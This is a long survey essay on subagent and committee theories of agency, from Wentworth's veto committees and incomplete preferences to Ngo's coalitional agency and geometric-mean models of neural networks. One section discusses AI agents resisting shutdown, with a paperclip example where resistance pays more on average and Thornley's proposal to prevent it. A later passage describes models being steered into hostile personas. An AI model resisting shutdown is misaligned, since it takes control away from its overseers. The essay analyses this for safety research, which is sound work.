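This could still be a bad deal for one of them. If offers to replace anchovy with pepperoni are very common, David will lose a lot of anchovy and get little back. The solution is to leave part of the contract to chance. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings. John gives up his veto for certain, while David rolls a die when they sign and gives up his only if it shows four or less. On average, 64 such evenings end like this:

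| Final pizza | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 |

The die keeps the number of anchovy evenings at nine, so the only change is that three mushroom evenings become pepperoni evenings. Each man gains one unit from each of those three evenings, so both totals rise from 207 to 210. If David gave up his veto every time, he would get only 208 and John would get 214.

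The contract also removes the problematic gap in their preferences. If the die shows four or less, they rank all five pizzas. Otherwise, only pepperoni and anchovy remain unranked, and these can share a number without conflicting with the other preferences. Wentworth and Lorell argue that, in general, two members can gain from such a contract whenever they both prefer one option to another and a third option is unranked against both. Without this pattern, the options fall into tiers, and numbering the tiers gives a utility function.

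Wentworth's original four pizzas don't contain the pattern, because mushroom is unranked only against pepperoni. It appears once we add pepperoni plus a penny, which is better than pepperoni but still unranked against mushroom. Since almost any real choice allows small improvements like this, the argument covers nearly every case of incomplete preferences that matters.

Wentworth and Lorell also apply it to markets. Most economists hold that real markets don't behave like a single maximiser. If they are right, traders are missing gains, and someone could earn a fee by arranging the contracts. The cost of designing the contracts and explaining them to the traders may be one reason nobody has.

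They present this as a sketch and list several gaps in it. John and David ignore the future while they trade, but plan for it when they sign. If they also looked ahead while trading, they would sometimes accept a worse pizza hoping to trade it for a better one, and the value of each pizza would change as time ran out. They also have to agree about which offers are likely. If they disagree, there may be no odds that suit them both, although bets between them might make up for that.

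### Avoiding losses without completing anything

Wentworth's committee refuses every swap between unranked options. Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, who both work on incomplete preferences in AI, let an agent choose either option. This removes the obstacle in the pizza example. If an agent has mushroom and knows that it can get anchovy and then pepperoni, it may take the anchovy because its preferences don't rule that out. It can then trade the anchovy for pepperoni without needing a contract.

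An agent that chooses freely between unranked options can end up with something it likes less than what it had. It might trade pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, even though it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) offers a rule that prevents this. The agent looks ahead at the plans open to it, rules out any that is worse than another, and may pick any of the rest. If it starts with pepperoni, it can keep the pepperoni or finish with anchovy, but it can't finish with mushroom.

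Petersen proved that agents who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. The result is easiest to prove for resolute agents, who choose a plan and keep to it. It also holds for agents who reconsider their plan at every step, under a restriction on how their plans can affect the odds, and for agents who predict their own later choices and reason backwards.

Someone who has picked a plan can look much like someone with complete preferences. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we would be wrong to conclude that it prefers hay, because tomorrow it might walk to the water.

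Unforeseen choices are harder to deal with, because the agent may have to favour one unranked option over another to avoid ending up with something worse than it could have had. Petersen shows that this happens only when new options appear, and only to a limited extent. If the options fall into several classes, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes, it will still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes, however many choices it faces.

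In the discussion below the article, Wentworth replied that Petersen had only moved the completion of preferences to the start, when the agent picks a plan, and that from then on the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that the agent still has no preference when it picks, and that predictions about its next choice depend on this. If it picks B from a menu of A, B and a slightly improved A, it may well pick the improved A when it sees the same menu again.

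Petersen seems right about what the choices reveal, because a mule that walks to the hay once may prefer hay or may be unable to decide. But Wentworth worried about whether a capable agent would keep acting as if certain outcomes were unranked. Petersen also hadn't yet worked out how his rule would combine with the other conditions in Thornley's proposal.

### What unranked options might be good for

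Wentworth and Lorell took up the question again because of a proposal by Thornley, who wants AI agents that pursue their goals well but don't resist being shut down. An agent with complete preferences will usually prefer some long runs to some short ones, which gives it a motive to keep itself running. So *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length.

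Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between longer and shorter runs will never pay to make one of them more likely. Similarly, a customer with no preference among ice-cream flavours would be foolish to pay a dollar to bias a wheel that decides which one she gets.

Suppose Thornley's agent makes paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90 per cent chance of a short run, in which it makes one paperclip, and a 10 per cent chance of a long run, in which it makes three. If it resists, it loses one paperclip at the start, so it makes none in a short run and two in a long one, but the chance of a long run rises to 90 per cent. Resisting gives the higher average, 1.8 paperclips against 1.2. But the agent compares short runs with short runs and long runs with long runs, and it allows shutdown because that gives one more paperclip in each case.

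Wentworth redescribed such an agent as a committee with one member for each time at which the shutdown might come. Each member wants the button pressed at its own time, so it vetoes any attempt to make another time more likely. He feared that the members would, like John and David, agree to hold off the shutdown in some situations and bring it about in others. In the latest version of his paper, from July 2026, Thornley reduces this threat by relying on what the agent will make sacrifices for. He also argues that a competent agent never gives any length of run a probability of zero. If so, the agent only has to choose between different odds of short and long runs, never directly between a short run and a long one.

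By 2026 the main criticism was about how much such agents give up. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained on Thornley's principle to collect coins in small grid worlds. In Thorstad's example, a game ends after two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press it because the longer game has more coins. Cullen's agents press it about half the time, and would do so however many coins the longer game offered. Thorstad compares them to a man who doesn't pay his taxes because he would be better off that way whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that paying keeps him out of jail.

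Thornley anticipates the comparison. The tax dodger makes a mistake because he would much rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail. The agent makes no such mistake, because it doesn't prefer a long run to a short one. This is a good defence of the agent's consistency, but the people who built it presumably do want more coins. In the paperclip case, they get 1.2 on average instead of a possible 1.8. Whether an agent that lets itself be switched off is worth that loss depends on how likely agents are to resist otherwise, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments haven't shown that they are likely to resist.

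The contract argument shows that a committee can do better than always refusing to move between unranked options, but it no longer looks like a proof that incomplete preferences must disappear. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities (2025)* even argues that a safe AI must have incomplete preferences, because the human interests it serves compete with one another.

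### Reproducing choices and producing them

Wentworth's original result establishes that a committee *could* have made a given set of choices, but not that one did. A committee that reproduces a system's choices is one representation of them, and the same choices usually have many. It may not be the mechanism that produces the choices inside the system.

Suppose a man owns one of ten paintings and wouldn't swap it for any of the others, whichever one he owned. A committee of two is enough to represent him if one member ranks the paintings in exactly the opposite order to the other, because every swap then displeases one of them. The first member's ranking can be in any order, so there are more than 1.8 million possible pairs, and the man's behaviour doesn't favour any one of them. The likeliest explanation is that he gets attached to whatever he owns, in which case he doesn't contain such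 a pair.

A comment on *Why Subagents?* pointed out that many different sets of subagents can express the same preferences. A single utility function can also express them if it depends on how an outcome came about. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) notes that an AI's utility function can cover its whole history, including its own actions. The man with the painting could have a utility function that subtracts a large amount for every swap.

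Economists who write about multiple selves are often careful not to claim that the selves are real. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots (2022)* describes a person who chooses any option that more than a fixed share of her inner voters endorse, and allows that these voters may be "fictitious or unobservable". Wentworth went further, writing that if an AI could someday read a person's values from a complete map of her brain, he would bet on it finding several negotiating optimisers rather than a single one, though he doubted that either picture was complete.

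His theorem gives little support to that bet. It does undermine one argument for a single optimiser, that evolution punishes waste and only a single optimiser avoids it. But by Petersen's results, an undivided agent with incomplete preferences can avoid waste too. To find out whether the members exist, we would have to look inside the agent or intervene on it. This is easy in a market, where we can inspect each trader's accounts, or remove a trader and see what the others do.

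The distinction also matters for the contract argument. John and David can sign a contract because they are two people, each with something to gain. Wentworth and Lorell say a single system could get the same result by binding itself in advance or changing its own preferences, but then the system as a whole needs a reason to do it. Petersen pointed out that his results don't rely on subagents, and that a group differs from a single agent with incomplete preferences. He accepted that collusion would be the main problem in an agent built from real subagents. Another participant thought a single agent might notice that its preferences divide into several complete rankings and trade these off against each other, as a committee would. It might, but an agent with that much foresight could follow Petersen's rule instead, and would then have no sure gain left to make.

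### How many selves a theory may use

A theorist who can add selves freely can explain almost any pattern of choices. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, prove this for a person with several complete rankings. One ranking decides each choice, and any of them may do so, so the selves take turns instead of vetoing each other.

One of their examples is a diner who chooses chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it offers steak, chicken and frog's legs. No single ranking fits, because frog's legs shouldn't affect which of the other two he likes better. Two rankings are enough:

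- steak, then chicken, then frog's legs;
- frog's legs, then chicken, then steak.

The first ranking explains why he takes steak from the full menu, and the second explains why he takes chicken when frog's legs are missing. But the two rankings disagree about every pair of dishes, so whichever dish he picks from a pair, one of them places it higher. They would also have fitted if he had chosen steak from the shorter menu, or either dish from either of the other two pairs.

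With three dishes, there are 24 possible patterns of choice from the full menu and the three pairs. A single ranking can produce only six of them, so a theory that assumes one predicts that the other 18 won't occur. Two rankings can account for any of the 24 if the theorist may pick the rankings after seeing the choices.

For *n* options, *n* − 1 rankings are enough. Any option that the person doesn't choose from the full menu can go second in every ranking, with each of the other *n* − 1 options first in one ranking. If she chooses one of those others, the ranking that puts it first explains the choice. If she chooses the second-place option, some other option must be missing, because she doesn't choose the second-place option from the full menu. The ranking that puts the missing option first then explains her choice. Kalai and colleagues also show that as the number of options grows, nearly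 all patterns of choice need all *n* − 1 rankings. They conclude that an explanation is less meaningful the more rankings it uses.

Even the smallest number of rankings that explains a person's choices may have nothing to do with how the person chooses. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake may simply like cake and not want to look greedy, yet explaining her choices takes at least three rankings with eight slices and ten with a thousand. For a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale, the number of rankings needed grows almost as fast as the number of candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that he may be better described as balancing two opposed considerations in every choice. So he might really have two parts even when the method gives hundreds of rankings.

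A more exact theory of how the selves reach a decision usually doesn't solve the problem. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) prove that even if the researcher specifies completely how the selves' preferences combine, the theory typically has no testable consequences until she also limits the number of selves. An earlier version (Ambrus and Rozen 2012) counts the "mistakes" in a person's choices, which are roughly the places where the choices depart from what a single ranking allows. Under an additional assumption, five selves per mistake are generally enough to explain the choices. A theorist who sees ten mistakes can therefore explain them all with fifty selves, but she may turn out to be wrong if she committed herself to two selves beforehand.

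The limit on how many subagents a theory can posit has to come from something other than the choices those subagents are supposed to explain. Ainslie offers one such limit by counting two interests as separate only if each can gain by forestalling the other. His rule qualifies because an observer can check, for example, whether a dieter keeps ice cream out of the house.

Veto committees allow fewer patterns of preference than selves who take turns. If no member objects to going from A to B or from B to C, none can object to going from A to C. A veto committee's preferences are therefore transitive and can't run in a circle, however many members it has. This makes Wentworth's hypothesis about people testable, and recent evidence is unfavourable. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports an experiment on choice under uncertainty in which people's preferences were both incomplete and intransitive.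 Models with several utility functions allow incompleteness but not intransitivity. Wentworth could appeal to a hidden state or reply that he claimed only an approximation, but he would then need to say what the state is or how good the approximation should be.

### What the members already have

If someone did find a veto committee in a person's head, it would explain why she sometimes refuses to switch between two options in either direction, even when offered a small inducement. It wouldn't by itself explain why a dieter resolves on fruit at noon and eats cake at nine, because a committee that vetoes a switch will keep vetoing it until the situation or its members change.

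It would also leave wanting unexplained. Dennett and Minsky required parts to be simpler than the whole, but in one respect the members are more capable than the person they are supposed to explain. She can't rank pepperoni against mushroom, while each of them can rank every pizza. Although a complete ranking is mathematically simpler than her incomplete one, a part that can settle every comparison is an idealised decision-maker.

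When the choice is between pizzas, a theorist can easily replace the members with simple mechanisms. One could be a detector that responds to pepperoni and blocks any swap that would remove it, and another could do the same for mushrooms. The arbiter is then just a circuit that lets a swap through when no detector is blocking it. But a member that ranks careers or cities has to recognise them and predict what life would be like with each one. The theory represents all of this by a number and doesn't explain how the member arrives at that number.

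The contract requires much more, because John and David have to estimate which offers are coming, work out fair odds and keep their word afterwards. If they are subagents in one head, they need abilities that Minsky thought his smallest agents lacked. Wentworth and Lorell mention that a designer, evolution or the training of a neural network might instead adjust the preferences beforehand, so that nothing inside the system has to bargain. Systems that miss fewer gains then do better, and the "contract" describes the result of that selection.

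Wentworth's construction in *Why Subagents?* stops after one step, because a committee of one is enough to represent a member with a complete ranking. This avoids the regress, so the choice is not, as one reader suspected, between agents all the way down and no agents at all. But the series ends with something that already has preferences, whereas Dennett's was supposed to end with a machine.

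## Agents made of agents at every scale

Wentworth's committee is one level below the person, and its members aren't committees themselves. Some researchers think that subagents have their own subagents, and that the same laws describe them all. On this view, the dieter's wish for cake, the dieter, her employer and her country are all agents made of smaller agents. Such a theory is scale-free, meaning that it applies equally to an agent, its parts and the groups it belongs to. A theory that gives each of three layers of the mind a different job has levels but isn't scale-free.

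The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Coalitional agency* (2024), reached this view by asking what happens to an agent's goals as it learns. Suppose a medieval believer, whose main goal is to get his soul into heaven, comes to think that there are no souls and no heaven. He can drop the goal or adopt something close to it, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. If his goals could never change, he would have to keep working out what would be best if heaven existed after all. A learner therefore has reasons to revise its goals as well as to protect them, and Ngo pictures the outcome as a bargain among the goals themselves. The picture rests on three assumptions:

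- Goals behave like subagents that pursue their own interests, understand the situation they are in, and try to preserve themselves.
- The agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal bargains with the others.
- Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they do affect how strong each goal's bargaining position is.

A fairly stupid subagent can then keep its influence long after cleverer ones develop, if it secured that influence early. Ngo says his childhood goals still affect what he does, and he compares this to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against central power. He leaves open what would make such bargains binding.

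### The trouble with adding up utilities

Decision theory has a standard account of how agents combine. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved, under assumptions that look reasonable, that if a group of expected-utility maximisers itself maximises expected utility, its utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Ngo argued in 2025 that this is a very bad arrangement for the members. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how many cakes they get, and value each extra cake as much as the last. If the weights are unequal, whoever has more weight gets every cake. If they are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cakes, so anyone could get it to give them all to Bob by offering it a crumb.

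Tossing a coin would be fair to Alice and Bob, but an agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes, and the loser would have good reason to back out. Alice and Bob may want an agent that values fairness between them, but no weighted sum of their utilities contains that value, because neither of them had it.

One reader answered that people who valued every cake equally would be happy with such a merger. Suppose a cake costs $1 to deliver to the person nearer that day's bakery and $2 to deliver to the other, and each is nearer half the time. With $12 a day, an equal split gives them four cakes each. An agent that maximises the total sends all twelve to the nearer person, so each gets six a day on average. Ngo agreed, but replied that such deals fail once the parties can lie or leave. Each has a motive to misreport what their cakes cost, and if Bob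 finds out that he will always be further from the bakery, he has no reason to stay.

Another reader argued that two agents should reject any merger if a different one would be better for both, and that every merger that passes this test produces a maximiser, though a coin toss may be needed to decide which one. Ngo replied with the example of a marriage. A couple's decisions would be most consistent if one partner made them all and took the other's wishes into account. But few people would give up that much power, since nothing would keep their partner considerate. Couples therefore accept some inconsistency so that each partner keeps some control.

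Ngo's replies are convincing for couples and countries. They apply to subagents in one head only if those subagents can deceive each other and back out of a deal, which is much less obvious. A detector that blocks any swap of pepperoni, for example, can't misreport anything.

### Markets for beliefs, auctions for actions, votes for values

Ngo wants subagents to combine through procedures in which each does best by acting honestly. In "I cut, you choose", for example, Alice cuts the cake and Bob picks a piece. Alice does best by cutting it evenly, and nobody has to find out how much either of them likes cake.

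Ngo starts building an agent out of such procedures from active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats a goal as a prediction that resists correction. When a goal doesn't match the world, the agent changes the world rather than revising the goal as it would an ordinary belief. For Ngo, a subagent is a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals, which may be as small as a desire for one object or as large as an ideology. The usual way to combine conflicting predictions is to average them, giving more weight to the more confident ones. Subagents can exploit this by adjusting their reports based on what they expect the others to report. Ngo would replace the average with three other mechanisms.

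Beliefs would come from a prediction market, where subagents buy shares in claims they consider underpriced and sell shares in overpriced ones. A subagent can then specialise in what it knows, and it profits by correcting any inconsistency it notices in the prices.

Actions need a different mechanism from predictions, because a plan is useful only if all of it happens. A subagent can profit from predicting just the shopping for a dinner party, but to make the party happen it needs the shopping, the cooking and the invitations. So Ngo suggests an auction in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a whole plan and the winner collects the reward. A subagent that expects ten units of reward has no reason to bid twelve, unless it is trying to mislead the others for the sake of a later auction, a possibility one reader raised.

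Ngo proposes that subagents settle differences in values by random ballot, because markets and auctions depend on later results and no result shows which values were right. A random ballot picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Suppose one subagent wants a holiday in the mountains and another wants the sea, each has half the votes, and each values its own choice at 10 and the other's at 0. The ballot then has an expected value of 5 for each. If both value a lake at 7, they gain by both switching their votes to the lake before the draw. Pairs that agree in this way can make deals with other pairs, forming coalitions of coalitions. However, subagents also gain by starting from extreme positions, because the others will then concede more.

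If all of this worked, an observer could treat the market's prices as the whole agent's beliefs and the results of the votes as its goals. Ngo conjectures that maximisers who bargained over how to make joint decisions would often end up with something similar, but he calls the work vague and tentative. The scheme also demands more of its subagents than Minsky's cross-exclusion, which works among agents that can only inhibit each other. A trader has to recognise a wrong price, and a bidder has to forecast what a plan will bring in.

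### What a theory of hierarchical agency should do

Jan Kulveit, another AI alignment researcher, thinks the study of agents made of agents lacks the mathematics it needs. His *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), an edited conversation with the AI model Claude, compares the subject to the study of conflict before game theory. Generals, gamblers and moralists all knew something about cooperation and betrayal, but he suspects that most people saw no use for mathematics there until John von Neumann and others found a common structure. He believes that what people know about companies, states and divided minds is scattered in the same way.

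His main requirement is for a theory to use the same kind of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent and so can't be part of a larger agent. The theory should also represent goals and beliefs, not only actions, and describe conflicts between levels, such as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal or a group gains agency at its members' expense. Ultimately, he would like it to define what it means for a whole person to be kind to her parts, which is what Schwartz asks of the Self.

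Kulveit has no settled answer about which collections count as agents. In practice he uses Dennett's intentional stance and asks whether attributing beliefs and desires to a collection helps predict it. This clearly helps with a company but probably not with a crowd in a shopping centre.

A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* sketched a more exact test with a game in which two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. If both flip, each could be acting on a purpose. For example, a player who wants the results to differ, and expects the other to match any definite choice, does best by flipping. But no shared purpose makes two flips the single best choice for the pair, because they could have directly chosen whichever of the four results they like most. So each player can have an intention although the pair has none.

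Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) develop the predictive test mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as an agent if a simpler model that treats the group as one rational player with one goal correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on its members. In one simulation, a thousand citizens of five countries vote on how much their countries should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and checked whether a model with only five players, one per country, could predict the new levels of pollution. When each country adopted its median voter's choice, the model's errors were 89 per cent smaller than those from predicting no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model's errors were 9 per cent larger than those from predicting no change, so by this measure those countries were hardly agents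 at all.

The test needs a safeguard, because anything counts as a perfectly rational agent if every outcome satisfies its goal equally. A stone on a hillside would qualify if its goal were satisfied equally well wherever it lay. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore require that an agent's behaviour changes when other things in its environment work differently. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be an agent in this stricter sense if none of its members adapt in this way.

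Some biologists would ask for more than successful prediction. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, requires a collective to renew the conditions it depends on and to have its own standard for what counts as staying viable. It warns against inferring agency from a collective's complexity.

### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) proved the first substantial theorems about coalitions of this kind in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They define an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, following the idea from active inference that an agent predicts what it is trying to bring about. For example, an agent that likes cats assigns a high probability to stroking one. The utility of an outcome to the agent is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to it. They chose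 the logarithm because language models are trained to maximise the log probability of their training text.

A group's distribution is then a weighted geometric mean of its members' distributions:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Here P₁(o) is the probability that the first member gives to outcome o, the weights β add up to 1, and dividing by Z makes the group's probabilities add up to 1. The result is another probability distribution, so it meets Kulveit's demand for the same kind of object at every level. Any member with positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability, because the group's probability for that outcome is then also zero.

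The formula is Harsanyi's weighted sum in another form, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Unlike in Harsanyi's version, the group doesn't always choose the outcome with the highest total. With equal weights, Alice and Bob's merged agent would give every division of the cakes the same chance. A crumb would shift the odds only slightly, but the agent wouldn't favour a fair division over an unfair one.

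Lee and colleagues say that a member benefits from the group if its expected log score is higher when outcomes follow the group's distribution than when they follow its own. Suppose two subagents have views about a person's Saturday. Both nearly always want to stay at home, but one has a slight leaning towards a swim and the other towards a film. The last column of the table gives the first subagent's expected log score when outcomes follow each distribution:

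| Distribution | Swim | Home | Film | First subagent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 0.070 | 0.900 | 0.030 | −0.386 |
| Second subagent | 0.030 | 0.900 | 0.070 | −0.420 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.046 | 0.908 | 0.046 | −0.381 |
| Ordinary average | 0.050 | 0.900 | 0.050 | −0.403 |

With the geometric mean, the first subagent's score rises from −0.386 to −0.381. The second's rises by the same amount because its distribution is the mirror image of the first. The geometric mean falls furthest below the ordinary average where the subagents disagree, so the swim and the film lose some probability to staying at home, which both subagents prefer.

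Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more possible outcomes, there are groups of any size in which every member gains, whatever the weights, as long as no single member has all the weight. They also prove that some sets of agents are so incompatible that no choice of weights benefits them all.

With only two outcomes, the members cannot all gain. Each member wants the group to give a higher probability to whichever outcome that member considers likelier, but the group's probability always falls between those of its members. With equal weights, if one member gives the first outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, the group's probability is about 0.79, so the second member gains and the first loses. If they give it 0.9 and 0.2, the group's probability is 0.6 and both lose.

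Unanimous gains are also impossible with an ordinary average, however many outcomes there are. Averaging amounts to picking one member at random and using its distribution. In the example, the first subagent gets its own distribution half the time, at −0.386, and its partner's the other half, at −0.420, for an average of −0.403, which is lower than it gets from its own distribution alone. The random ballot that Ngo proposed for values is similar, except that each voter names a single favourite and can agree on a compromise before the draw.

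These gains mean less than they seem to, because being "better off" in the group is largely a matter of becoming more certain to get the outcome one already wanted most. The first subagent would score −0.105 if the person were certain to stay at home, far better than it does with its own distribution or the group's. So an agent in this theory doesn't act in the way that scores best by its own measure, and it could score higher than it does in the group just by acting more predictably.

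The theory also applies across levels, within limits. If a member splits into subagents whose weighted geometric mean is the member's distribution, the group's distribution stays the same. But when a member gains from being in the group, some of its subagents may lose. Suppose the first member consists of two equal subagents, one with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and the other with about 0.001, 0.989 and 0.010. The expected score of the first, which strongly favours swimming, falls from −0.36 to −2.40 in the group, even though the member it belongs to gains. Lee and colleagues compare this to a person who shares a group's aims but whose desire for sleep may conflict with them.

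None of this shows which parts a system actually has. Two identical subagents that both assign probabilities of 0.046, 0.908 and 0.046 would produce the same behaviour on Saturdays as the swimmer and the film-lover, although neither would gain anything from the other. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is the geometric mean of any number of different subagents. As with Wentworth's committees, the mathematics provides many representations of a system's behaviour but no way to tell which one matches its mechanism.

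### Helpful and hostile personas

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the Waluigi effect, named after the wicked counterpart of the friendly Luigi in Nintendo's video games. Users of language models have reported that after a company trains a model to be helpful, it can become easier to get the model to play a hostile character.

In the theory, a model is a weighted group of such characters. Suppose training gives more weight to Luigi but leaves the model's overall distribution almost unchanged. Luigi's extra weight makes kind replies more likely, so another change must offset this. Either the other friendly characters lose weight or the unfriendly ones gain it. If Waluigi is the only unfriendly character and none of the friendly ones loses weight, Waluigi's weight must increase.

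The result depends on requiring that the model barely change. Fine-tuning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so this is a reasonable simplification. But if the company lets the model move as far as Luigi's extra weight would take it, nothing has to cancel the effect and Waluigi need not grow.

A second theorem covers the case where the model may change only by a small, fixed amount. In that case, deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing him reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone does, at least to a first approximation. Lee and colleagues say that they haven't found such characters inside any particular model, and that the names stand for components of a mathematical description.

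### Whether the parts of a mind are agents

The strongest form of the view, that every agent consists of cooperating subagents, is false. One critic of Ngo pointed out that a simple chess program is a useful agent with no subagents, since it just searches through moves and scores the resulting positions by a fixed formula. Ngo's considered claim is about agents that have to form new concepts and deal with many kinds of problems.

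The same critic doubted it even for those. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms, each with its own job, but it looks and behaves like a single jellyfish. The critic argued that members of such a close coalition turn into gears of one machine, and that an observer can predict the whole without thinking about the members. A kidney, for instance, is less like an agent than its cells are.

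Ngo replied that whether this happens depends on how well the whole can plan. The chess program Stockfish can safely ignore the usual rules of thumb because it calculates so far ahead, but nobody can calculate that far ahead in ordinary life. If one part of a person makes a clever and convoluted plan, it helps to have another part that strongly senses the plan will fail, even if it can't find a flaw in the reasoning. This is a good reason for one mind to keep different ways of thinking, but it doesn't show that each of them is an agent, because an alarm triggered by plans like those that failed before could do the same job.

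Another reader asked why an ordinary agent couldn't just consult several points of view before it chose. Ngo answered that one could also say economists don't need the concept of a company, since individuals could sign separate contracts. Economists still use the concept because some things, such as a fight over a firm's hiring rules, are very hard to follow one contract at a time. So the case for subagents depends on whether they make a mind easier to predict.

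Kulveit and one of his readers disagreed about whether minds consist of agents. Kulveit expects that people will be able to model the first generally intelligent AI systems as composite, much as they can model a human mind, and he thinks a theory would help them specify how an AI's values should change over time. He also points out that the whole doesn't have to be more powerful than its parts. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, has a little agency of its own, but far less than its members do. These points explain what a theory would be good for if minds do consist of agents, but they aren't evidence that minds do. The reader replied that a group of agents is a very poor model of a single human mind, of little use and more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The reader also expected the first such AI systems to have separate components, but didn't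 expect those components to be much like agents.

Evolution gives a more specific reason to doubt that the same laws apply at every level. Another reader observed that the parts of one animal survive and reproduce together or not at all, so selection strongly favours cooperation among them. Members of a community can do well at each other's expense, so selection favours competition among them as well as cooperation. If so, a theory that fits communities may be wrong about an individual mind.

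### Where the series ends

When asked how his subagents differ from simple learned habits, Ngo said that many important ones are so sophisticated that almost any description of them would also describe a whole human. A theory that uses such subagents to explain agency relies on homunculi, even if the subagents help explain conflict. If their parts were equally sophisticated, and so were the parts of those parts, without end, the regress would be as bad as the one that begins with the inner viewer.

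Ngo doesn't think they are. In *Coalitional agency* he grants that the lower a subagent's level, the less plausible it is that the subagent understands its situation. He later accepted a critic's suggestion that the division ends with parts that have very simple tasks. One part's only task might be to pick up a cup within the next second. An observer could still give it a utility function, with 1 for picking up the cup, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over, but the task takes so little planning that it hardly matters whether the part is a planner or a reflex.

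This stops the regress the way Dennett and Minsky did, by making the parts simpler until a machine could do their work. But it also limits how scale-free the theory can be. A part that reaches for cups doesn't trade on its beliefs, bid for plans or protect itself in negotiations. According to *Notes on Compositional Agency*, a set of unsigned online notes, Ngo has suggested in conversation that a part must understand its situation to count as a subagent. By that standard there is a lowest level of subagents, and whatever explains them lies outside the theory.

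The biologist Michael Levin rejects any sharp boundary between agents and non-agents. The *Notes* interpret him as saying that a system with a certain degree of agency consists of parts with slightly less, and so on down. That series can reach zero in a finite number of steps. But to explain anything, an account must also say what each level can do that its parts can't, and how the parts together produce that ability.

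The theorems about geometric means don't require the parts of an agent to be simpler than the whole. A subagent with views about swimming, staying at home and going to a film splits into others with views about all three, and each of those can split again. Whether a part may share the whole's abilities in this way is disputed, but this division doesn't explain how anything comes to favour one outcome over another.

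A common design for learning programs comes closer to explaining that. As Jørgensen and colleagues describe it, an "actor" chooses whichever action a "critic" scores highest, while the critic only tries to make its scores match the rewards that follow. Neither part aims at reward, but together they behave as a single agent that does. Each part still has its own goal, but a programmer can replace both parts with a few rules for adjusting numbers after each action. Those rules aren't agents, so the explanation is no longer scale-free at the point where it accounts for the goal of the whole.

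## Whether a part may have the same abilities as the whole

In Dennett's theory, the parts of a mind become simpler at every level, but Schwartz believes that a part can contain further parts much like itself, and scale-free theories apply the same laws to agents and their subagents. The underlying disagreement is about whether a part may have the ability that a theorist wants to explain. Some philosophers think it never makes sense to say that a part has that ability. Dennett allows a part to have a simpler version of it, and others see nothing wrong with a part having the ability itself.

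### Words for whole animals

Bennett and Hacker, a neuroscientist and a philosopher, hold that no part of a person wants, believes or decides anything. An aeroplane flies, but its engines don't. To give a part an attribute that only the whole can have is what they call the mereological fallacy, mereology being the study of parts and wholes. Their argument about the mind runs as follows:

- It makes sense to say that something wants or believes only if it makes sense to describe it as behaving in ways that show this.
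- It makes no sense to describe a brain, or a part of one, as behaving in those ways.
- So it makes no sense to say that a brain, or a part of one, wants or believes anything.

Suppose a small girl sees the cat run under the sofa and goes over to look for it. Her behaviour shows that she thinks the cat is there. Her prefrontal cortex can't walk to the sofa, or look puzzled when there is no cat. The first premise restricts belief to the sort of creature that could show it in behaviour. This doesn't make belief the same thing as behaviour, since people can believe things without showing it.

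Dennett (2007), in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology*, replied that parts of the brain have only diminished versions of such abilities. A child who says her father is a doctor, but has little idea what doctors do, only "sort of" believes it. Similarly, a part of someone's brain might sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. His deliberately absurd term for these abilities was "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo". He thought describing parts this way helped scientists form hypotheses and break complicated processes into manageable ones.

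Bennett and Hacker answer that the child does some of what believers do, such as pointing to her father's office when someone asks where the doctor is, but no part of her brain does any of it. They joke that a brain is also "sort of" an ocean, because it has waves and currents. They also ask whether sort of believing something gives a part of the brain a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

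Dennett can meet this demand when he knows the mechanism. To say that Minsky's End "sort of believes" the tower is high enough is a short way of saying that it has compared the tower's height with a stored number and will now stop Builder. But if we say that Find "sort of understands" which blocks it may take, without knowing how it avoids the ones holding up the tower, we only hide the fact that we haven't explained how it chooses.

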